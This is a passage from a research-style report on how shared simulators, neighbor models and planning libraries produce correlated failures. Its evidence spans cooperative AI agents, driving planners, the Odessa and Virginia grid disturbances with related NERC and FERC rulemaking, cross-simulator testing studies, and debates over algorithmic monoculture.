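The agents in the second row cooperate almost perfectly with one another but very badly with the outsider. A developer who tested them only against each other would have wrongly concluded that they could play with strangers. Steering similar training toward the written conventions raised the score with the bot from 4.41 to 21.97, so a shared convention can help a lot when the partner follows it too. Giving the language models the conventions changed their scores with bots trained on recorded human games by only about a point, lowering them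 for both Claude models and raising them for both GPT models.

Agents can also coordinate without an explicit convention. On one kitchen layout in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 with themselves and 36 with one another. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 with themselves and 191 with one another. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. This is partly because Chirra and colleagues had asked for programs that cooperate with unknown partners. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

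Shared knowledge from pretraining may also help the agents cooperate. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six layouts, so it probably had not memorized solutions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reported an earlier experiment with Hanabi, in which teams mixing two language models scored between the levels that each model reached with copies of itself. Researchers also suspect that overlapping training data causes language models to make the same errors, so the shared background that helps agents cooperate may also make them fail together.

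### When a common neighbor model helps

Two controllers trained with the same neighbor model each learn the move that works best against it. When they meet, both make that move, and the outcome is good only if the move also works well when both controllers make it.

| Situation | What the neighbor model does | What both controllers learn | What happens when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players must pull the same one of ten levers | Always pulls lever 3 | Pull lever 3 | They always succeed |
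| Two cars meet on a narrow road | Keeps right | Keep right | They pass safely |
| Two lanes narrow to one | Always brakes | Push ahead | Neither gives way |
| A room is too cold | Nothing | Remove 90% of the deviation | The room becomes too warm |

The lever game is a simplified version of one by Hu and colleagues. Players who chose at random would match only once in ten tries, so training with the same partner clearly helps. A common neighbor model helps when controllers need to make the same choice, but it can do harm when they need to divide something between them, such as the order of passing or the size of a correction.

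A convention can also settle who goes first if it depends on something both cars can observe. For example, the rule "the car on the left goes first" gives two identical planners different roles. A planner trained with a neighbor that always brakes does not learn such a rule, because it can go first every time.

Self-play avoids part of this problem. A planner that pushes ahead among copies of itself will crash, so training favors behavior that works when every car uses it. But separate training runs can arrive at different conventions, as the Hanabi agents did. *CounterPlay* (2026) also lists driving conventions incompatible with human behavior as a known limitation of self-play.

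The evidence from driving is hard to interpret. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play planner on 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. It scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by self-play, 47.2 among SMART cars and 45.1 among IDM cars. Familiarity with the traffic may explain part of the difference. But three planners that had not trained by self-play also scored 5 to 6 points higher among the self-play cars than among IDM cars, so the self-play traffic was probably easier for all the planners. The self-play planner gained more points, 14, but the plain IDM planner gained slightly more in proportion to its score.

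Training planners to imitate human drivers before self-play may reduce the risk that separately trained planners develop incompatible conventions, provided they all stay close to human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains a network to imitate recorded human drivers and then continues with self-play. The resulting network drove more like people than one trained by self-play alone, on every part of a realism score. That score doesn't measure how well separately trained planners drive with each other.

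These results don't show what would happen when two companies' planners meet if both had trained among cars that always yield. The nearest case is nuPlan's IDM planner, which Hagedorn and colleagues found did badly among IDM neighbors, but that planner follows a formula and isn't trained. A direct test would train two planners separately among IDM cars and then put both into the same merge. Researchers could build this test on the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, which already lets one trained policy drive the traffic around another.

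## Evidence from power grids planned with common equipment models

Power grids provide the best-documented field evidence on common models, because investigators reconstruct large disturbances from recorded measurements and publish their findings. But engineers write the rules and choose the thresholds for most grid controllers, so no training process searches for behavior that exploits a simulator's errors. Grid evidence can still show whether planners who test with similar models miss failures that many separately owned machines share.

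### Inverters, ride-through and library models

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid carries. The generator in a gas or coal plant is a heavy spinning machine, and physics largely determines how it responds to a disturbance. An inverter's response depends on its software and settings, which can disconnect it within milliseconds.

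Disturbances are routine on power grids. A broken part or a lightning strike can cause a short circuit, called a fault, which lowers the voltage in the surrounding area until automatic switches isolate the damaged line, often in less than a tenth of a second. Ride-through means staying connected through a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. If many power plants disconnect instead, a small fault can lead to a large shortage of power.

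Planners look for such problems by simulating faults on a model of the whole regional grid. This model includes smaller models of power plants and large customers, which serve the same purpose as neighbor models in a driving simulator. Each plant's owner supplies the plant's model, which can be an equipment-specific one from the manufacturer or a generic one from a standard library. A library model is a set of equations for a class of equipment, such as solar plants, with parameters that are set for each site.

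The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, publishes the design aims of the library models for solar plants. Any planner should be able to use the models without signing a confidentiality agreement. The models should represent a plant reasonably well where it connects to the grid, but not necessarily inside the plant.

Library models also idealize the voltage wave. They are phasor models, which track the wave's size and timing. Some inverters disconnect because of a spike that lasts a fraction of a cycle, which a phasor model can't represent. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models calculate the actual wave from moment to moment, but this takes far more computation.

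### Losses that planning did not predict

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada. NERC (2025) analyzed 10 large disturbances since 2016 in which solar plants and other sources with inverters unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totaled nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. A month later, NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) put the total at more than 15,000 MW. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies afterwards.

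The total covers nine years, and the average event was about 1,500 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. NERC chose these events because something unexpected had happened, so they show that planning models can miss large failures, but not how often the models are right. The losses increased as the number of inverters on the grid grew, so the increase isn't a sign that the models got worse.

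### The 2022 disturbance near Odessa

On June 4, 2022, a fault near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants to cut their output by about 1,700 MW. According to ESIG's *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, no phasor or EMT model of the affected plants could reproduce their response. NERC's report on the disturbance makes a weaker claim about the EMT models, which it calls unverified, but either way planners had no reliable model of these plants.

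One manufacturer's inverters accounted for 1,115 MW of the loss, roughly two-thirds of the total. ERCOT (2022), which operates most of the Texas grid, sorted that manufacturer's losses by cause. Inverters disconnected because of excess current at two sites (435 MW), a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave at three sites (385 MW), and excess voltage at one site (295 MW).

The three sites in the middle group are the most informative. Their inverters disconnected when the voltage wave jumped by more than 15 degrees, or about 0.7 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid. This protection is meant for local distribution lines, where such a jump can be a sign that a section of line has separated from the grid. If solar panels keep that section energized, it can injure a worker who assumes it is dead. Large plants on the transmission grid don't need the protection, and neither do the inverters themselves.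 The inverters had it because UL 1741, an American product safety standard, requires it for certification.

So because of a common certification requirement, equipment at several sites had an unnecessary protection that could disconnect it. The requirement explains why the protection was there, but not necessarily why its threshold was 15 degrees. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or turning the protection off, but each plant's owner had to request the change.

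### Settings in the plants and in their models

In June 2024 NERC sent plant owners a formal alert asking for their equipment settings and the models they had submitted. So few answered that NERC extended the deadline from September to November. Many owners didn't have the information at hand, and several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms.

For 150 plants, NERC compared four sources: the settings owners reported from the field, the model values they entered on the form, the model files they submitted, and the model of the whole interconnected grid. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two sources matched.

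| Setting | Typed model values and model file | Field and model file | Field and whole-grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 96% | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of the response when frequency is high | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of the response when frequency is low | 69% | 41% | 46% |
| Voltage below which ride-through mode begins | 93% | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage above which ride-through mode begins | 95% | 52% | 37% |

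For the two voltage thresholds, owners' model values nearly always matched their model files but often differed from the values on the equipment. A planner who compared the model values with the files would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

Default values could produce this pattern. An owner who doesn't know a site's settings can leave a library model's example values in place, or a consultant can copy the values from an earlier project. The same wrong number would then appear in the models of many plants. But the table counts only matches, not the size or direction of the differences, so it can't distinguish common defaults from independent typing mistakes, which would also lower the percentages. Some of the reported field settings may also be wrong, since owners had so much trouble finding them.

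NERC also found that 66% of the reported protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters. Many plants would therefore disconnect in disturbances that their equipment could survive. Any model based on the full capability would overestimate the ability of all of these plants to stay connected.

In May 2025 NERC followed up with a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind. It asked planners to publish specific performance requirements and to check models against measurements of the real equipment. It asked owners to make sure software updates don't reset a plant's controls to factory defaults, because a reset could give separately owned plants the same settings again. Owners and planners had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by August 18, 2025, but they faced no penalty for not carrying out the actions. NERC had found that plant owners were not following its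 earlier voluntary recommendations.

### Data centers that left the grid together in 2024

Large customers can also disconnect together, which leaves the grid with too much power instead of too little. Frequency and voltage then rise.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a part failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches isolated the line, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so each reconnection caused another dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, reports six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 66 milliseconds, with voltage falling to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's equipment worked properly and disconnected no customers, but data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected themselves from the grid.

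NERC asked the owners why. Data centers have backup systems that take over the moment the voltage drops. Data centers with batteries usually return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, while those with a flywheel and a diesel engine usually stay off the grid until someone switches them back.

Some data centers also had a scheme that counts dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within one minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. Bauer (2025), in a presentation for NERC, called this "3 strikes you're out". About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

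The scheme is reasonable for a single data center, since repeated dips may signal a longer outage. But all the sites that used it were counting the same dips on the same grid. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, so any site set to disconnect after three dips in a minute would have done so at that moment, whoever owned it.

According to NERC's timestamps, the first four dips came within 22 seconds and the last two almost a minute later, so no one-minute period contained more than four. A site set to disconnect after four dips would have left about five seconds after the others, and this rule would not have disconnected a site set to five. If owners had chosen different numbers, the loss would have been smaller and more gradual.

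### The larger event of July 22, 2026

On July 22, 2026, at 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Data centers again switched to backup power, this time in two waves. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, called it the largest such event in its history. Another event in the same area on February 17, 2025 had involved about 1,500 MW.

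Published figures for the 2026 event range from 3,000 to 3,800 MW or slightly more, partly because they measure different things. The more exact figures come from *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which contains preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy.

| What the figure measures | MW |
|---|---|
| First wave, according to Dominion | 2,970 |
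| Second wave, according to Dominion | 1,099 |
| Sum of the two waves | 4,069 |
| Fall in demand in Dominion's area (17,448 to 13,579) | 3,869 |
| Fall in demand across PJM (99,984 to 96,205) | 3,779 |

The best single figure for the drop is about 3,800 MW. The "3 GW" in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) is close to the first wave alone, but it may be an early estimate. The two waves add up to 200 MW more than the drop in Dominion's area, possibly because some customers had already reconnected when the second wave disconnected. The timelines also disagree, since PJM recorded its full drop 55 seconds before Dominion's time for the second wave.

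The loss was about 22% of demand in Dominion's area and 3.8% across PJM. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024, but the grid suffered no serious harm. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour.

PJM considers the data centers' voltage ride-through a likely cause of the disconnections. The second wave had a different trigger from the first: the voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, and the high voltage made others disconnect. The reaction of some controllers disturbed others, as with the air conditioners in the previous section.

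The dip-counting scheme may have caused much of the first wave. In 2024 the switches reconnected the line about 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the fault. In 2026 they reconnected it immediately and then after 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds. Dominion recorded the first wave at 24 seconds, shortly after the third and fourth dips. That timing is consistent with the scheme, but neither company has confirmed that it was responsible. In January 2025 NERC had advised grid operators to consider data centers when they set the schedule for reconnecting a line, but this line's schedule was almost the same in 2026 as in 2024.

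### What planners had assumed about large customers

Before the 2024 event, planners prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for the loss of so many customers at once. NERC later recommended that utilities require models of how large customers respond to disturbances and study how much demand a fault could remove. This suggests that many planning studies had assumed data centers would keep drawing power after a fault.

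To find the problem, planners would have needed both a battery backup model that included the counting rule and a simulation of several reconnection attempts. A standard study simulates only one fault, which the switches clear. In that test, a data center set to disconnect and stay off the grid after three voltage dips stays connected or comes back within moments. The rule is easy to leave out of a model because a site's response to a single dip looks harmless.

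### Separating three possible causes

Similar equipment settings, an omission common to planning models, and poor data about individual sites may all have contributed to each of these events.

| Event | Similar equipment settings | Omission common to planning models | Poor data about sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odessa, 2022 | Well supported: three sites with the same needless protection | Likely: no model reproduced the plants' response | Likely: many models in the 2024 alert didn't match the equipment |
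| Virginia, 2024 | Well supported: most of the loss came at the third dip | Likely: studies had not considered such a loss of demand | Likely: NERC had to ask the owners why they had left |
| Virginia, 2026 | Likely, but not yet confirmed | Uncertain: two earlier events had revealed the risk | Likely, but not yet documented |

Similar settings are the best-documented cause of the joint disconnections, but they provide the least evidence about the effect of shared models. The inverters near Odessa would have disconnected at 15 degrees even if every planner had used a different simulator. The same is true of the data centers, whose owners apparently chose the settings to protect their computers. There is no evidence that the owners tuned them in a common simulator. A better planning model could still have helped, because planners who saw the problem in advance could have asked for different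 settings before the sites were connected.

The common omission supports the claim about shared models more directly, because it works like a fault in a shared test. Odessa is the stronger of the two cases, since planners there had models of the plants and the models failed. In Virginia, planners seem to have shared an assumption about customers rather than particular software, and planners with different software could have made the same assumption.

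Poor site data is partly a rival explanation. Bauer (2025) wrote in March 2025 that NERC still needed to understand the ride-through of every data center. If each owner submits a wrong setting for a different reason, the remedy is better records, and the library model may be fine. But if the wrong values come from the same defaults, poor data is itself a shared error.

Planners could test this by putting a plant's true settings into its library model and rerunning the recorded disturbance. If the model then disconnects as the plant did, the error was in the data, but if it stays connected, the model lacks something. Existing models could represent at least one behavior that owners had left out. Some inverters stay connected but stop supplying current while the voltage is abnormal, and after a 2018 alert NERC advised owners on how to modify their models to include this.

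Planners who rely on similar models can overlook a failure that many sites have in common, and this has happened repeatedly on real grids. None of these events shows that a shared model caused the equipment to behave alike, so the grid evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about learned controllers.

### Rules in progress in late 2026

Data centers have so far been outside NERC's mandatory standards. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to change that. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) explains that NERC had until December 31, 2026, to write standards for computational loads, which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and to revise its rules so that the owners of these loads must register.

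NERC (2026) opened five draft standards for comment until September 18. They cover how sites such as AI data centers and crypto miners connect to the grid, what modeling and operating data their owners provide, and how the sites coordinate their protection systems with the utility's. The drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

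NERC's first set of standards does not require data centers to ride through, or stay connected during, any specified disturbances. ERCOT (2026) describes the strategy as starting with procedures and leaving out technical details that are still changing or that may differ between regions. Wharton expects a minimum ride-through requirement in 2027. The first set does call for data on when sites disconnect and how they recover, which should improve planning models.

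In September, PJM (2026) proposed rules that would require large computational loads to ride through voltage and frequency changes within set limits, and would govern how they return to normal power use after a fault. A PJM official compared the data centers with earlier wind and solar plants, whose inverters had also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members responded to that problem in 2019 with voluntary guidelines.

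Like carmakers that tune their systems just to pass a test, owners could set their equipment to disconnect exactly at the required limit. A disturbance slightly beyond that limit would then disconnect every site. In its Level 3 alert, NERC partly avoids this problem for inverters by asking for ride-through up to the equipment's capability, which varies by product.

The rules for inverters are further along. In Order No. 901, issued in 2023, FERC told NERC to write standards for inverters in several stages. A February notice from FERC (2026) lists five proposed standards that NERC submitted for the second stage, including one on modeling data. Work on a standard for the more detailed EMT models has been slower. In August 2026, Texas RE, the regional body that oversees reliability in Texas, listed that project as on hold.

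### The trade-off in approved model lists

Grid planners have good reasons to require models from an approved library. A model of a whole interconnected grid combines plants from many owners, and planners in different areas need to exchange and inspect it. If two studies disagree, a common library rules out one possible reason. Manufacturers' own models can contain private code, which makes them harder to check.

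The drawback is that a behavior missing from the library is missing from every study that uses it. A second planner who repeats the study with the same library will get the same reassuring answer. If a planner accepts only library models, an owner with a more accurate model can't use it to show the problem.

In its 2024 alert, NERC considered library models sufficient for modeling the whole grid, but recommended equipment-specific models for detailed studies, such as those done before a plant connects. NERC's guidance and a FERC order call for both kinds, but NERC found that only a small share of plants had submitted both.

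Equipment-specific models reduce sharing but don't eliminate it. The five largest manufacturers supplied 83.1% of the capacity that owners reported to NERC, so an error in one manufacturer's model could affect studies of many plants. But a manufacturer's model and a library model are less likely to omit the same thing, and if their results differed, planners would know there might be a problem.

Two models can also agree and both be wrong, as the voltage thresholds in owners' forms and files often were. In its Level 3 alert, NERC therefore asked for reports that compare both kinds of model with the measured response of the actual product. Such tests typically cover a single inverter, while a plant may have hundreds, with settings chosen on site, so NERC also asked planners to compare operating plants with their models. An approved list that depended on such comparisons could keep studies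 comparable and still show what the library leaves out, provided the recorded disturbances include the kind that makes plants disconnect.

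## Testing across simulators, and the choice between variety and a common standard

Grid planners can compare a library model with a manufacturer's own model. Developers of driving software can similarly run the same scenario in two simulators, which is called cross-simulator testing. If the outcomes differ, at least one simulator is wrong about that scenario.

### One pedestrian in two simulators

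*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing PeVi in both. PeVi is a system that warns the driver about pedestrians but doesn't brake. In every scenario the car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed vary.

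A search program looked for the most dangerous combinations. Forty searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios, all of which ended in a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
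| Unsafe scenarios found | 229 | 236 |
| Still unsafe in the other simulator | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| Car and pedestrian no longer came close | 106 | 24 |
| Pedestrian detected at first, but missed in the other simulator | 38 of 171 | 0 of 164 |

A developer with only PreScan would have investigated 151 failures that did not appear in Pro-SiVIC and missed 38 that appeared only there. The study included no real driving, so it is unknown which simulator was closer to a real street.

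Borg and colleagues kept the scene as plain as they could, without buildings or shadows, but some differences remained between the simulators. PreScan's default pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps her arms like a sprinter. The simulators also model sensors and movement differently.

The two sets of failures would have led engineers to different explanations. In PreScan, most failures involved a fast car, while in Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only shared pattern was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car traveled at 72 km/h or more.

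The search probably caused some of the disagreement. It keeps the scenarios that look worst in one simulator, which tend to include those where that simulator exaggerates the danger. This is the optimizer's curse again, with test scenarios in place of policies. It can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to failures found in either simulator and only PreScan's mostly disappeared.

Borg and colleagues recommend that developers use several simulators and choose measurements that depend little on a simulator's internal parts. The pedestrian's distance from PeVi's warning area usually changed by less than a meter between simulators. But the time to collision, which comes from the sensor model, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the scenarios transferred from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan.

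### Searching for failures that simulators agree on

Borg and colleagues compared the simulators after each search had finished. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) made the comparison part of the search. Their program, MultiSim, looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in two simulators. They tried it on three such systems, all of which steer from camera images, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey.

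Each test is a road described by the angles and lengths of its segments. MultiSim starts with 20 random roads and has the system drive each one in two simulators. It favors roads that differ from those already tried and on which the car strays far from the center of the lane, by similar distances, in both simulators. It combines and alters the best roads and repeats the process for several hours. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 meters from the center in both simulators.

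Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the failures five times in the third simulator, which the search had not used. They called a failure valid only if it occurred all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for an older method that searches two simulators separately and then compares the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

The results behind these averages vary widely. With BeamNG and Donkey, about 99% of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping system but only about a quarter were valid for another. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for the second system. A developer would have trouble knowing in advance which pair to use.

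MultiSim's lead over single simulators is also partly a result of the design. A MultiSim failure has already occurred in two simulators and has to recur in only one more, while a failure from a single simulator has to recur in two. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and by that measure the results are mixed. For one system, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. For another, two of the three pairs found clearly more than any single simulator.

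### What agreement between simulators can miss

Sorokin and colleagues call a failure "invalid" if it appears in only some of the simulators. This saves engineers from investigating failures caused by a simulator's own faults. For example, the car in the Udacity simulator could not steer as sharply as those in the others, which may explain why so many failures appeared only in Udacity.

When simulators disagree, the one with the different result may be the only one that models the danger. Suppose three simulators include a merge, but only one has drivers who refuse to brake. A planner that forces its way into the lane will crash in that simulator and pass in the other two. A search for scenarios on which the simulators agree would avoid this one, even though it is the most useful test available.

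A faster version of MultiSim makes this problem worse. It uses a classifier, trained on earlier runs, to predict whether the simulators will disagree about a road. If the predicted probability of disagreement is above 70%, the program discards the road without simulating it. This raised the average number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3 for one system and changed little for the others. The discarded roads mostly lay on the border between those the car could handle and those it couldn't. Small simulator errors matter most there, so a developer has good reason to look at these roads.

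Agreement between simulators also can't reveal something they all omit. The roads in this study had no other traffic, so the simulators could produce identical results without testing any interaction between vehicles. Two simulators that use IDM may both show a merge as safe because neither includes a driver who speeds up to close the gap.

MultiSim can also search for the scenarios where simulators disagree most, which Sorokin and colleagues did to collect training examples for the classifier. A developer could use a list of these scenarios to decide which ones to try on a test track, where driving a real car could show which simulator is right.

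Before that, the developer should rule out chance. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) reports on 128 CARLA scenarios, each run ten times with the same driving system. In 31.3% of them, the number of violations changed from run to run. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes passed safely, sometimes got stuck facing another car and sometimes crashed. If a developer runs a scenario only once in each of two simulators, a difference between the results could therefore be noise. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, produced no such changes, but this doesn't make it more accurate, since a simulator can give the same wrong result every time.

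### Other remedies

Developers and regulators have several other ways to look for shared errors, and each can reveal only certain kinds.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Different neighbor models in training and testing | Habits that work only against the training neighbors | Behavior that both models leave out |
| Hidden or rotating scenarios | Tuning to a published test | Faults in the simulator or scoring code that runs the hidden scenarios |
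| A planner that ignores other road users | A broken score, or neighbors that always make way | Rare behavior missing from the traffic |
| Shared incident reports | Omissions common to all simulators | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |
| Disclosure of simulator versions | Who else may have a known fault | Faults that nobody has found |

Changing the neighbor model probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because public simulators already allow it. In the Waymax experiment, a planner trained among cars that always stopped for it did far worse among cars that didn't. But if every developer tests with the same second model, they will begin to tune their planners to that one too, so testers would have to change it from time to time.

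An examiner who keeps the scenarios hidden could also draw a different set for each carmaker, as Knight and Leveson did for their student programs, so that the tests don't all miss the same faults. The scores would then be harder to compare, although including a few of the same scenarios in every set would help.

A planner that ignores other road users, like the one that exposed the fault in NAVSIM's scorer, can also expose a bad neighbor model. If the planner rarely crashes in dense traffic, the simulated drivers are probably getting out of its way.

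Incident reports are the only remedy in the table that adds information from outside the simulators. A useful report needs enough detail for other companies to rebuild the event, including what the other driver did and when. Even a detailed report shows only how that driver responded once, not what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. Someone also has to act on the report. NERC's review of the 2024 data center disconnections did not prevent a larger disconnection in 2026.

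Disclosing simulator versions takes almost no effort. In the CARLA scenario whose results varied most, Osikowicz and colleagues saw the car drive through a street barrier in one run because of a software bug. They named the release, 0.9.10.1, so anyone else who used it can check earlier results for the same bug. A company that doesn't record which versions it used can't check even its own tests this way.

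### The dispute over variety

None of these remedies settles whether developers should share a simulator. Economists and philosophers have debated a similar question in hiring, where many firms may use the same algorithm to rank applicants.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared tool can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the tools it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

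If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank the candidates independently, their first choices often differ, and then both get their first choice. The firm that hires second is therefore better off with an independent ranking when the algorithm is no more accurate than the evaluators, but better off with the algorithm when the algorithm is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it and ranking independently.

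Just above that point, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But both would do better if neither adopted it, because a rival with a weaker evaluator more often passes over the best candidate, who is then available to the other firm. Both firms therefore choose rationally and end up with worse hires on average, even under ordinary conditions.

Raghavan also co-wrote the main reply, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), with Hedden. They accept the theorem but point out that the loss it shows is modest and arises only under certain conditions. They also cite *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), which limits how large the harm can be. As Hedden and Raghavan describe the result, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when each chooses for itself.

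Hedden and Raghavan's most important argument is that a single system can contain variety. A central system could average all the firms' rankings and give every firm the result. In their simulation of hiring from a pool of 1,000 people, the averaged ranking produced the best hires, independent rankings (where each firm uses its own) did almost as well, and one ordinary shared ranking did worst. The averaged ranking uses everything the firms know together for every decision, while each decision made with independent rankings uses only a small part of it.

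Two firms can't hire the same person, so their hires must differ somewhat even if they rank candidates identically. But in driving, nothing prevents ten planners from making the same bad merge. Hedden and Raghavan recognize this limit and give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. The limit also weakens the theorem as an argument about simulators.

### Whether one combined simulator would be enough

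The earlier example with ten developers can test the argument about averaging. Waiting for a wide gap was worth 70 points and squeezing into a narrow one was worth 60, but each simulator rated squeezing at either 80 or 40, with equal probability. Suppose all ten developers use the average of ten independent simulators. The average exceeds 70 only if at least eight simulators rate squeezing at 80, which happens in 56 cases out of 1,024.

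| | One shared simulator | Ten separate simulators | Average of all ten, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per developer | 5 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Chance that at least five choose wrongly | 50% | 62% | 5.5% |
| Chance that all ten choose wrongly | 50% | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Hedden and Raghavan's argument holds up well here. The combined simulator cuts the average loss by about 90%. Separate simulators are better only at preventing all ten products from failing at once.

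However, this result depends on the simulators' errors being independent. If all ten simulators contain the same neighbor model and that model causes the error, averaging their results does not reduce it. Hedden and Raghavan make the same objection to their opponents, whose models also assume independent errors.

Averaging can also hide a danger that only one simulator models. In the merging example from the first section, pushing in was the better choice if fewer than 1% of drivers refused to brake. Suppose 2% of real drivers refuse, and one simulator models this correctly while the other nine include no such drivers. The average is 0.2%, so pushing in scores better in the combined simulator. A developer could instead compare each policy's worst result across the simulators and choose the policy with the best one. This would take the danger into account, but a single simulator that models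 a danger that doesn't exist could then make every car too cautious.

*PolySim* trained a single controller for a humanoid robot in three simulators at the same time. This controller had a 52.8% higher success rate in a fourth simulator than one trained in only one of the three, and also worked on a physical robot without further training.

The developers also give a proof that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than the best single one. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any of its members, and it uses the best possible mixture, which nobody can identify without knowing the real world exactly. If three simulators set a floor's friction at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, an equal mixture is right on average. If the true value is 0.6, the mixture is less accurate than the best of the three. Real data can help when all the simulators err in the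 same direction. According to *Physical AI*, one study of robots that push objects found that mixing real and simulated data during training worked better than training in simulation first and then adjusting the policy with real data.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning over time. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few unlucky results can make everyone abandon the better option permanently, whereas if separate groups keep their own records, one of them will probably keep choosing it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record leads to the wrong conclusion more often than separate records do.

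A combined simulator could have this effect on carmakers. If it underrates a maneuver, no company tries the maneuver on a road, so no one collects the data that would correct the error. With different simulators, some cars would merge where others wait, and companies would eventually learn from the records which was better. But some cars could crash in the process, and a crash does much more harm than a disappointing hire.

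A combined simulator stays varied only if separate teams keep maintaining its parts, but a company that can use the combined version for free has little reason to pay for its own simulator. Hedden and Raghavan concede that combining many systems may be infeasible.

### How much variety one data set can provide

Developers who share data might still hope to get independent products by training them differently. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a learner with one data set can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

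Whether using a variety of models helps depends on why the models fail. Sometimes the data contain no examples of a type of case. Suppose that drivers who speed up to close a gap appear in one of every 10,000 recorded scenes. A data set of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. The chance falls to 1% with 46,000 scenes and 0.01% with 92,000. Training ten models instead of one on the same scenes doesn't change these figures. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems no training method can avoid this need for more data.

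In other cases the data are adequate, and a model fails because of random choices made during training. Retraining with new random choices can then help. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of a joint failure on a given case shrinks exponentially with the number of models if the training method is stable and is right on that case reasonably often. A method is stable if the same random choices usually lead to the same answer on the case, even with a different sample of data. Stability can require a great deal of data, so they consider it more practical to split the data and train each model on a separate part.

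Splitting the data gives each model less to learn from. But as the amount of data grows, the guaranteed upper limit on joint error falls faster for two models each trained on half of the data than for one model trained on all of it and used twice. An organization that holds common recordings could therefore give each developer a different portion. Each product might be slightly worse, but the products might fail together less often.

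This only works if the recordings include the relevant cases. nuPlan's recordings exclude night driving, so any division of them would leave every developer without night data. The theory also covers models that give yes-or-no answers, not controllers whose actions affect what they encounter next. But its distinction between missing data and random choices applies to simulators too, because a new random seed won't prepare a planner for a driver who closes a gap if no simulated driver does.

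### The case for a common standard

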